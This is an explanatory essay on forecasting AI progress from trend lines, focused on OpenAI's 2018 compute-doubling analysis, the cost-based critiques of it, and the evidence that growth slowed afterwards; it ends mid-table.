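# Can AI progress be predicted from trend lines? The 2018 compute trend and other cases

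## What makes a trend line a forecast

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line to past measurements of a quantity and extending it into the future. In artificial intelligence (AI), people have done this with the computing power used to train models, scores on standard tests (benchmarks), and the length of tasks that models can complete. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the research organisations Epoch AI and METR among the groups that do this systematically. The review credits similar methods with a reasonable record in neighbouring fields, and gives the example of Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

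The 2018 AI compute trend has a poorer reputation. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI developer OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, but growth slowed sharply soon afterwards. Whether that failure was typical depends partly on what people wanted from the trend line and how much Amodei and Hernandez had decided before they saw the data.

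### Compute and doubling time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. The 2018 analysis measures it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A footnote in the analysis, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, rounds this to 10^20. Each addition or multiplication counts as one operation, at any numerical precision. The analysis aims to estimate the operations a computer actually performed, which is well below the number its chips could perform at peak speed.

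For example, Amodei and Hernandez estimated in two ways how much compute it took to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. Amodei and Hernandez assumed that the processors ran at a third of that speed and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. When they counted the operations in the network directly, they got 0.0054. Both figures equal about 5 × 10^17 operations.

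Quantities that grow this fast need a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Two formulas convert between the usual ways of stating it:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

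yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

A quantity that grows eightfold in 24 months has doubled three times, so its doubling time is 8 months and it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a few years. In five years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of 5.7, one that doubles every year by 32, and one that doubles every six months by 1,024.

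### Fit, continuation and capability

A straight line on such a chart raises three questions: whether it fits the past data, whether it will continue, and what AI systems will be able to do if it does. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

Fit is the easiest to establish and the least informative about the future. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) quotes the statistician's warning that "a model that fits the data well does not necessarily forecast well." Least squares, the standard method of fitting, chooses the line that minimizes the total of the squared distances to the known points, so those distances are a poor guide to the errors on new points. In the section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* of their textbook, Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos conclude that only new data not used in the fitting can show how accurate a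 forecast is. Statisticians call a comparison with such data an out-of-sample test, and a comparison with the fitted data an in-sample one.

When waiting for new data would take too long, an analyst can run a hindcast, which means fitting the method to the data available at some past date and scoring it on what followed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score and found that a forecast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. This is a fair test of the slope but a weaker test of the measure, because the score dates from 2025 and a forecaster in 2024 could not have chosen it.

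Anyone who forecasts that a trend will continue is making a claim about whatever produces it. Extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. An analyst who understands the process can do better. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how many people remain uninfected can say roughly when an epidemic will slow. For a process that nobody understands, Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, proposes a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under a suitable Pareto distribution, the chance that a trend of age *a* ends within *t* further years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 2/9, or 22%, chance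 of ending within two years. He admits that he does not know what the distribution means in the case of AI. The result also depends on the start date chosen, and someone who thinks the present trend began in 2024 gets 50% from the same formula.

Predicting capabilities from a trend line requires further evidence. Amodei and Hernandez thought compute per model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are, but they cautioned that past trends are not enough to predict how long growth will last or what will happen while it does. They also listed important results that had used little compute. One was the transformer, the design behind later language models, which *Attention Is All You Need* introduced in 2017. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 900 times less than a machine translation system in the same analysis, so even a perfect forecast of the largest training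 runs would not have predicted it.

### What the forecaster has to fix in advance

Later data can count against a trend line only if its author specifies in advance the measure, the rule for including data points, the period, the shape of the curve, and the prediction interval, which is the range in which the author expects the outcome to fall with a stated probability. Leaving any of these open makes a good fit easier to get and therefore weaker evidence for the trend.

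The choice of measure can decide the shape of the trend. Computer chess improved along a nearly straight line for decades when measured in Elo, a rating system for players. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) used this to argue that exponential growth in the inputs to AI sometimes brings less than exponential growth in performance. Some readers replied that linear gains in Elo are really exponential gains in quality. Both readings are possible because a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains a fixed number of points each year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by a constant factor each year. Game results don't settle whether rating or odds is the true measure of skill, so an author who has seen both curves can pick the one that suits the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a related objection in *Yudkowsky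 Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which metric to graph, even if it didn't look gradual at the time.

Criteria for including data points are usually looser than they sound. The 2018 chart covers selected results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. Two careful people could apply these criteria and choose different results. Because the chart requires heavy compute use, it shows the high end of compute use at each time and leaves out the transformer.

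An analyst who can also choose the first and last year, or add a breakpoint (a date at which the slope supposedly changes), can often find a stretch that looks straight. Clark and McCracken explain in a working paper on economic forecasting that if one variable helped explain another during any part of the sample, the usual in-sample test will show a relationship, but predictive power out of sample can be harder to find. The AI series are also short. Joel Becker, who works on METR's measurements of task length, defends trend lines in *Straight lines on graphs* but concedes that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a break in trend from noise.

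The choice of curve matters most when a forecast extends far beyond the data. METR fits an exponential to its time horizons, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that models complete half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens, to METR's 15 leading models. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential, and implied that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. The lower error does not show that the sigmoid is the better forecast, because the two curves were fitted differently. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives early and late models equal weight. The sigmoid minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the longest recent horizons the most weight, and it had one more parameter to adjust. The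 paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair and entirely in-sample, and it presents the sigmoid as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. According to Alexander, the next model released, which neither curve had been fitted to, did not fall on the sigmoid, though one point cannot settle the shape.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015) observe that complex models fit existing data better than simple ones and tend to predict new data worse, unless the added complexity captures something real. Defaulting to the simplest curve is also risky, and so is assuming that a trend will bend. Alexander points to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, while the rates kept falling.

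These choices multiply, so four candidate measures, two inclusion rules, five starting years and three shapes make 120 possible lines. It would be odd if none of them fitted well. In the social sciences, the usual remedy is preregistration, a dated public record of the hypothesis and the planned analysis. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* explains that without it, a researcher can find a pattern in a dataset and then "test" it on the same data, which is circular. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* attributes some of this to ordinary biases such as hindsight, and warns that it leads to overconfidence whether or not the researcher intends it. A post-hoc trend, one whose measure, points or period somebody chose after seeing the data, may still turn out to be right, but its good fit is only weak evidence that it will.

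### Why the steep lines get noticed

Selection affects which trends people write about, as well as the data within each trend. Few people write about a quantity that is growing at an ordinary rate. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the growth OpenAI had reported "astoundingly fast" and said that this deserved some analysis. That is a sensible reason to look at a trend, but it means that the trends under discussion are a biased sample of all trends.

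An example shows the size of the bias. Suppose that twenty quantities all double once a year, and that noise gives each estimated slope a standard error of 0.2 doublings a year. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the steepest of the twenty estimates will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, at 1.37 doublings a year. Anyone who publishes that estimate will report a doubling time of under nine months instead of twelve, and later data will seem to show a slowdown that never happened. Medical researchers call the same mechanism selective outcome reporting. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* notes that publishing only the measures, time points or groups with favourable results can make a treatment look more effective than it is.

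A single outlier can distort a trend line just as much. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, its first five base-2 logarithms are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The sixth should be 5, but one exceptional project raises it to 8, and growth then returns to its old path.

| Year | Steady doubling (base-2 log) | Data (base-2 log) | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
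| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.57 |
| 10 | 10 | not yet known | 13.71 |

The fitted line rises by 1.43 doublings a year, a doubling time of 8.4 months instead of 12. By year 10 the line is 3.71 doublings too high, so the forecast is about 13 times too large (2^3.71 ≈ 13). This error is hard to detect from the fit, because the line accounts for 89% of the variation in the logarithms.

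The stray point's position matters more than its size here. If the same excess of three doublings had occurred in year 3, the slope would have been 1.09 and the forecast for year 10 only 2.2 times too high. Points at the end of a series affect the slope most, and a stray point is likely to be there if a startling new record prompted someone to draw the chart.

### Surprise

In forecasting, a surprise is an outcome outside the range the forecaster stated beforehand. Astonishment is different because it doesn't require an earlier numerical estimate.

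The six points above show why a forecaster has to record the range and its probability in advance. The textbook formula for a regression line, which assumes independent and normally distributed errors, gives an 80% prediction interval for year 10 of 10.4 to 17.0 doublings. The outcome, 10 doublings, falls outside that interval but inside the 90% interval, which runs from 9.1 to 18.3. If neither interval was recorded, the forecaster can later choose the 90% interval and count the forecast as correct, while a critic can choose the 80% interval and count it as wrong. The 90% interval is also hard to contradict because it covers growth from 550-fold to 330,000-fold.

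Some methodologists doubt that advance records deserve so much weight. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference. The argument is strongest when a procedure leaves the analyst no choices, and a hindcast made with such a procedure can be a real test. But the argument does not apply to judging whether an outcome was surprising, because that depends on what somebody expected, and nobody can reliably reconstruct an expectation once the outcome is known.

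Even a recorded miss proves little alone. A forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will still miss one time in ten, and has only a 35% chance of getting through ten independent forecasts without a miss. This is why Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, asks for a large sample of forecast errors. He also asks for criteria set in advance and a comparison with reasonable alternative methods. Large samples are hard to get in AI because there are few series, and they are probably not independent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that confidence should rise when trends in compute, benchmarks and task length agree. But if the same spending drives all three, they will tend to rise and depart from their trends together, so their agreement may be little more evidence than a single trend line.

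## The 2018 OpenAI analysis and the forecasts made from it

OpenAI published *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018 with a chart of fifteen AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017. The chart's trend line showed compute doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Within nine months, other people had used the trend line to argue that human-level AI might be close, that the growth would soon become unaffordable, and that progress was likely to slow. The growth slowed soon after publication, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates it at 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

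### The fifteen systems

Amodei and Hernandez applied their criterion of heavy compute use loosely. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, is on the chart at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, 1/200 of what AlexNet had used a year earlier. A 2014 translation network used 0.018 petaflop/s-days, almost 700 times as much as DQN, but OpenAI left it off as an example of modest compute. Perhaps 0.000027 was a lot for a game-playing program in 2013, but field isn't part of the criteria. Including DQN matters because an unusually low point near the start of a series makes the fitted line steeper.

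When a publication gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations. For AlexNet, they started with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. They doubled this because each step contains two operations, then tripled it because learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. They then multiplied by the 1.2 million images in the training set and the 90 passes through it. The product is 4.9 × 10^17 operations, or 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. Their published figure is 0.0054, presumably because they used less rounded inputs.

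For publications with less detail, they worked from processor time, usually with an assumed utilisation of 33% of peak speed. OpenAI published both estimates for five systems:

| System | Task | Counted operations (petaflop/s-days) | Processor time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
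| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Automated network design | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The two methods never differ by more than a factor of 1.4, which is within the factor of 2 to 3 that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for. The agreement depends a little on their choices. For Deep Speech 2 they assumed 50% utilisation, and the usual 33% would have given 0.16 petaflop/s-days, about half the counted figure. They said they departed from the default when they had specific information, and they confirmed most of their estimates with the systems' developers.

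The large estimate for neural machine translation is much less certain. The published experiments used 96 processors for nine days, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But the production system trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the 2.5 by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 250.

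### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

The subtitle of the analysis cites a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI's worked examples don't include AlphaGo Zero, but Carey gives its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 320,000 times AlexNet's. That is about 18 doublings in the roughly 61 months between the two systems, or one every 3.4 months. These two points alone therefore give the same doubling time as the line through all fifteen.

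Errors in the two estimates could not have changed the doubling time much. If AlexNet's figure were three times too low and AlphaGo Zero's three times too high, the true increase would be 33,000-fold and the doubling time 4.1 months. If the errors ran the other way, it would be 2.9 months. Measuring from AlexNet to the translation system, about four years later, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months on OpenAI's central estimate, so the fit did not depend on one record-breaking run.

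The choice of end date matters far more. The largest 2015 system on the chart, Deep Speech 2, appeared in December, about 39 months after AlexNet. It used 0.30 petaflop/s-days, 52 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a doubling time of nearly seven months. From Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero, compute grew 6,200-fold in 22 months, doubling in less than two months. About 70% of the doublings therefore happened in the last third of the period, and the 3.4-month line averages a slower stretch and a much faster one. Someone who had extended the AlexNet-to-Deep Speech 2 line in December 2015 would have predicted about 2.8 petaflop/s-days for October 2017, more than 600 times too little, whereas later extrapolations of the published trend predicted too much.

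Amodei and Hernandez explained the uneven growth by dividing the period into eras according to how people trained models. Before 2012, researchers seldom used graphics processors (GPUs) for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the largest used 10 to 100, though adding more brought diminishing returns. From 2016, new techniques, such as training on very large batches of data and searching automatically for good network designs, let researchers use many more chips at once. Specialised chips such as Google's TPUs also helped. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth partly to faster hardware, but mainly to the use of more chips in parallel and a willingness to pay for them.

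This account gives reasons to doubt a long extrapolation. Going from one chip to a hundred was cheap in 2012, when the chips were consumer graphics cards. Going from a hundred to ten thousand costs a hundred times as much, and the next hundredfold increase costs a hundred times more again. To keep compute doubling every few months, developers would need new techniques and much larger budgets.

OpenAI later changed the figures in its headline result. The original version, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, although the chart's caption said 3.43. It compared this with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's Law, which would have produced 12-fold growth over the period analyzed. The current version gives 3.4 months for AI and two years for Moore's Law, which lowers the 12-fold figure to 7-fold. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 only corrects the rounding, but the change to Moore's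 Law widens the gap between AI and ordinary hardware progress without any new data on AI. The rounding also affects forecasts. Over five years, a 3.5-month doubling time gives 145,000-fold growth and a 3.4-month doubling time gives 205,000-fold, while the "factor of 10 each year" in OpenAI's text gives 100,000-fold.

In 2019 OpenAI added an addendum with eleven older systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network from 1959. The compute estimates for these systems are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because old papers often leave out hardware details. Between 1959 and 2012 compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's Law, and OpenAI concluded that there were two eras, divided around 2012. It saw little effect from the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed, though it had left out expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules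 that attracted much of the early investment.

The older data make it very likely that growth sped up at some point. The date is less certain, because the original chart also began in 2012. More importantly, the addendum extended the series back by 53 years but added no newer systems. Its chart still ends with AlphaZero in December 2017, even though the text describes the fast era as lasting "from 2012 to now". OpenAI could have used nearly two years of new systems for a first out-of-sample test, but did not.

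### Forecasts for the next five years

Amodei and Hernandez saw several reasons why the trend could continue. Start-ups were developing AI chips, and some claimed they would deliver large gains in operations per watt within one or two years. Researchers could combine different ways of using chips in parallel. Companies also spent most of their neural-network compute on running finished models, so they had many chips that they could use for training instead. But Amodei and Hernandez expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency. They thought the trend could continue for "several more years" with enough economic incentive, and concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term."

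That sentence is hard to prove wrong with later data, because it gives no date or probability and warns against confidence in one outcome without predicting the other. Somebody who gave the trend a 30% chance of lasting two more years could have agreed with it. It was reasonable policy advice, since Amodei and Hernandez wanted governments to prepare for the possibility that the trend would continue.

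One of the supporting arguments in "AI and Compute" was weaker than it sounds. "AI and Compute" estimated that the hardware for the largest runs had cost a few million dollars, noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and inferred that "absolute limits remain far away." But $1 trillion is only 200,000 times $5 million, and if chip prices had stayed constant, spending on the trend would have grown by that factor in five years.

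Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, was less cautious when he testified before Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on 26 June 2018. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* repeats the 300,000-fold increase and adds, "We expect this trend to continue." It mentions more than 45 start-ups that were building AI hardware, most of them with proven technology. The five-year figure belongs to a separate, weaker claim that current computing methods allow "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years."

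In his spoken testimony to the subcommittees, he applied the five-year forecast to the trend itself. In the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he describes the doubling every three and a half months and says "we expect this to continue for the next five years", using only proven hardware. As an illustration, he said that if a phone battery that lasts a day had improved as much since 2012, it would now last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million. That further increase is a factor of 125,000, or about 17 doublings, which over 60 months is one every 3.5 months.

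Unlike anything in the original analysis, the spoken forecast specified a measure, a rate and a date. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, it implies a training run of about 230 million petaflop/s-days, or 2 × 10^28 operations, by the middle of 2023. If compute had only doubled every year until then, the spoken forecast would have been too high by a factor of almost 4,000, even though the written sentence about substantial increases would have been right.

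Brockman was more cautious about AGI when Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why his view differed from that of the Government Accountability Office, whose chief scientist had just testified that AGI was unlikely for decades. He replied that the growth of compute did not mean AGI would come soon, only that nobody could rule it out. As long as the hardware growth lasted, he told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, "we're in a fog and it's hard to make confident projections." He did not qualify the forecast for compute itself.

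### When the money would run out

Two weeks later, Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast "a bold prediction". He argued from computing prices and spending, without relying on a theory of AI. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute grows tenfold in 0.97 years, while the price of a computation takes between 4 years (at the long-run rate) and 12 years (at the more recent rate) to fall tenfold. Almost all of the growth therefore has to come from higher spending, which has a limit.

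Carey used two methods to estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, including preliminary runs. DeepMind, the company that built it, had reportedly spent up to $35 million on hardware also used for other projects, from which he estimated $10–30 million. The final run would have cost $35 million at the public rental price for Google's chips, but Google's internal costs were perhaps a tenth of that, so he estimated $3–10 million in all. He set the private ceiling at $20 billion, about the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google, and the government ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, the share that the Manhattan Project had reached at its peak.

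The rest is arithmetic. Measured in powers of ten a year, cost grows at the rate of compute minus the rate at which prices fall:

slow price falls: 1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95

fast price falls: 1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78

A tenfold rise in cost therefore takes between 1.05 and 1.28 years. Carey's footnote has 1.13 to 1.39 years, because it treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in a year when it is the number of years that one tenfold increase takes. Correcting the slip brings the ceilings closer by a few months:

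| Ceiling for one run | Growth in cost from $10 million | Carey's estimate (years from July 2018) | Corrected (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, private | 2,000-fold | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion, government | 20,000-fold | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with chips 1,000 times cheaper than expected | 20 million-fold | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey's conclusion that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years comes from the first and last rows. He also counted from July 2018, although AlphaGo Zero dates from October 2017, so on his own assumptions the trend should reach the ceilings about nine months earlier still.

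The argument is strong because it depends little on the inputs. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the trend would have lasted only six to eight months longer. If the ceiling on private spending were $200 billion instead of $20 billion, it would have lasted little more than a year longer. For the same reason, the five-year forecast looks implausible. On Carey's assumptions about prices, after five more years at that pace, a single training run in 2023 would have cost between $80 billion and $550 billion. To keep the cost to $20 billion, chips would have had to become about 70 times cheaper per operation in those five years, but even at the faster of Carey's two rates they would become only 18 times cheaper.

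Carey's argument, though, only limits how long the trend could last. He presented his dates as upper bounds and pointed out that the trend might stop earlier, for example if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people hoped. An end in 2018 fits the argument as well as an end in 2022. The argument was a good reason to reject a long extrapolation, but it couldn't be used to predict when, within the next few years, the growth would stop.

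Two later estimates, made with more data, came out close to his. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, written after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, started from the same $10 million and calculated that spending alone could sustain 11.5-fold annual growth only until 2022. She thought specialised chips might have improved computing per dollar by as much as threefold a year since 2016, still well short of 11.5-fold. She also said many of the hardware start-ups had not been very successful so far. Her best guess was that growth would slow.

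Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of training models at cloud prices in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that takes its title from OpenAI's analysis. One petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on Google's chips at their maximum speed, so the 3,600 used to train GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser deliberately chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem, and thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth. They then extended the trend line and found that a model on it would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

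Cheaper computing would delay these dates only slightly. If the compute available per dollar doubled every four years, the last date moved to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Recent prices gave little reason to expect even that much improvement, since Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 a model on the trend line would need every one of the chips in use for three years. A tenfold error in that estimate would move the date by one year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it had not broken already.

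### Comparisons with the human brain

Besides cost, Carey considered what the trend would reach before it ended, using estimates of the brain's computing power as milestones. The estimates AI Impacts had collected have a median of 10^18 operations a second. Simulating a brain at that speed for the eighteen years of a childhood takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the trend would reach that amount in about three and a half years, roughly when private money would run out. Carey reasoned that an AI system with that much compute should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old has learned, provided that its learning algorithm was as efficient as a human's and that it had similar data and similar built-in knowledge.

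Estimates vary enormously around that median. The lowest estimate of the brain's speed, 3 × 10^13 operations a second, implies that a childhood takes about 200 petaflop/s-days of computation. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as much to learn Go. Either the low estimate is wrong or the provisos about algorithms and data matter more than the amount of compute. Either way, passing such a milestone is weak evidence that human-level AI has arrived. The highest estimate, 10^25 operations a second, puts a childhood at 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, more than the trend could reach before it became unaffordable.

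Carey knew that AI systems learn more slowly than people and tried to allow for it. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which is about 285 years of play at an hour a game. The trend would need another 14 months to reach the compute for simulating a brain for 285 years instead of eighteen. A third milestone, re-running the evolution of nervous systems, needed at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days and was decades away. Carey guessed that building AGI would be easier than re-running evolution, but left open whether it would be easier or harder than the 285-year simulation.

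Carey also offered a check that doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were separated by about 18 doublings of training compute, which he counted as six years of growth. Anyone who thinks the gap from AlphaGo Zero to AGI is larger than the gap from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero should expect AGI to take more than another six years, even if the trend continues. This check has the advantage of comparing AI systems with each other, but nobody has a scale for measuring either gap.

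### Lower returns to compute

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that the trend was a reason to expect powerful AI later, whereas most people who cited it took it as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. His argument was that people already knew roughly how much AI had improved since 2012. If compute had grown much faster than they had thought, each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they had thought. And since compute could not keep growing that fast, they should expect progress to slow fairly soon.

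He pointed out that people interpret similar figures this way in other fields. When spending on drug research rises exponentially and the number of new drugs doesn't, people in the pharmaceutical industry worry about its future. Anyone who reads rapidly growing inputs as good news for AI needs a reason to treat AI differently.

A rough calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose that progress is proportional to the number of doublings of compute plus the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a given result requires. Lohn and Musser report that matching AlexNet's performance took 25 times less compute in 2018 than in 2012. That is 4.6 doublings in six years, or about 4 in five years. Three observers then look at the same five years of progress:

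| Observer | Doublings in the past five years | Expected doublings in the next five | Expected pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks compute doubles every two years and will continue to | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 6.5 | Same as before |
| Knows the OpenAI data and expects the trend to continue | 18 + 4 = 22 | 22 | Same as before |
| Knows the OpenAI data and expects compute to double once a year | 18 + 4 = 22 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 41% of the old pace |

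The first two observers make the same forecast. Learning that compute had grown faster raises the expected growth of compute but lowers the expected progress from each doubling, and the two changes cancel. Only the third has a reason to lower the forecast. So Garfinkel was right that the OpenAI data alone give no reason to expect faster progress, and his pessimistic conclusion follows if compute was the main driver of progress and its growth was about to slow. The size of the expected slowdown depends on how much of past progress came from compute. If algorithms had contributed as many doublings as compute, the third observer would expect progress at about 64% of the old pace.

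The calculation's assumption that every doubling of compute is worth the same is the part of the argument most open to challenge. If a system becomes generally capable once its training compute passes some threshold, past returns are a poor guide to what happens beyond it, and faster growth in compute means reaching it sooner. *On AI and Compute*, an essay that discusses both Carey and Garfinkel, begins its reply to Garfinkel by comparing the compute in an AI system with the computing power of a human brain.

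Garfinkel had anticipated this in a note. He wrote that anyone making a threshold argument has to estimate the threshold without relying on past returns, show that the trend will reach it before the money runs out, and show that having enough compute is nearly sufficient for building the system. He doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly. Carey's milestones support his doubt, since estimates of the compute needed for a single childhood differ by a factor of more than 10^11. Still, the note does not show that returns stay constant. Garfinkel puts the burden of proof on people who expect them to rise, and they could meet it with evidence about how capability responds to compute.

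He also noted that the OpenAI series covers only the best-funded projects, so if progress depends mostly on the compute that a typical good researcher can use, the growth of the largest runs implies relatively little about future progress in either direction.

### The slowdown in Lohn and Musser's figures

By January 2022 there were four years of data after AlphaZero, enough to check whether the trend had held. Lohn and Musser wrote in their introduction that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3." But later in the same report they found that GPT-3 was below the trend line and concluded that growth "may have already started to slow down."

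Lohn and Musser's own figures support the second answer more strongly than they say. On the first page of their summary, they state that one of the largest models released in 2020 used 600,000 times more compute than AlexNet. OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was 300,000 times, so the record had doubled about once in two and a half years. Even averaged over 2012 to 2020, a 600,000-fold increase means a doubling time of 4.8 months.

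They probably underestimated the break because of the level at which they drew their line. It reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 used 3,640, which put it only 5.5 times below the line, or about eight months behind. But with a 3.4-month doubling time, the same line passes through about 36 in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero, the most famous point on OpenAI's chart, had used 1,860 by then, some 50 times more. Anyone who had started from AlphaGo Zero, as Carey did, would have expected about a million petaflop/s-days in May 2020, more than 280 times what GPT-3 used. The choice of starting level therefore determined whether GPT-3 appeared to be about eight months behind the trend or more than two years behind it.

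Lohn and Musser also considered a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which Nvidia's engineers had estimated would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train. If such a model had appeared in October 2021, it would have been a year behind even the lower line. The largest model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced that month had about half as many parameters.

CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later said that compute for the largest models had grown steeply through most of the 2010s and seemed to be growing more slowly in the 2020s. A forum post makes the same point in its title, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. In *Projecting compute trends*, Epoch AI returned to the question of how long the growth could last. It started from a doubling time of six months and warned that a naive extrapolation was unlikely to be a particularly good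 prediction. Over five years, a six-month doubling time gives about 200 times less growth than the 2018 trend line.

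## What happened to training compute after 2018

In April 2021, Alex Lyzhov checked the 2018 trend line against newer systems in the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, adding his estimates for the largest recent models to OpenAI's chart. The compute used in the largest run had doubled less than once in the previous three years, compared with about ten times in the three years before that. He concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

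By OpenAI's own figures, it is only just true that the compute record doubled "less than once". AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017 and GPT-3 used 3,640 in May 2020, so the record rose by a factor of 1.96, or 0.97 doublings, in 31 months. Lyzhov's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is slightly higher, at about 2 × 10^23 operations, which makes GPT-3 only 1.5 times larger. His "about ten" doublings matches the trend line over three years (36 months / 3.4 months per doubling = 10.6). The actual records had risen faster, doubling 12.6 times in the 22 months between Deep Speech 2 and AlphaGo Zero.

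### How far behind the line

Lyzhov estimated that by April 2021 a model on the trend line would need roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Extending 3.4-month doublings from AlphaGo Zero gives a much larger gap:

| Date | Doublings since October 2017 | Compute on the line (petaflop/s-days) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
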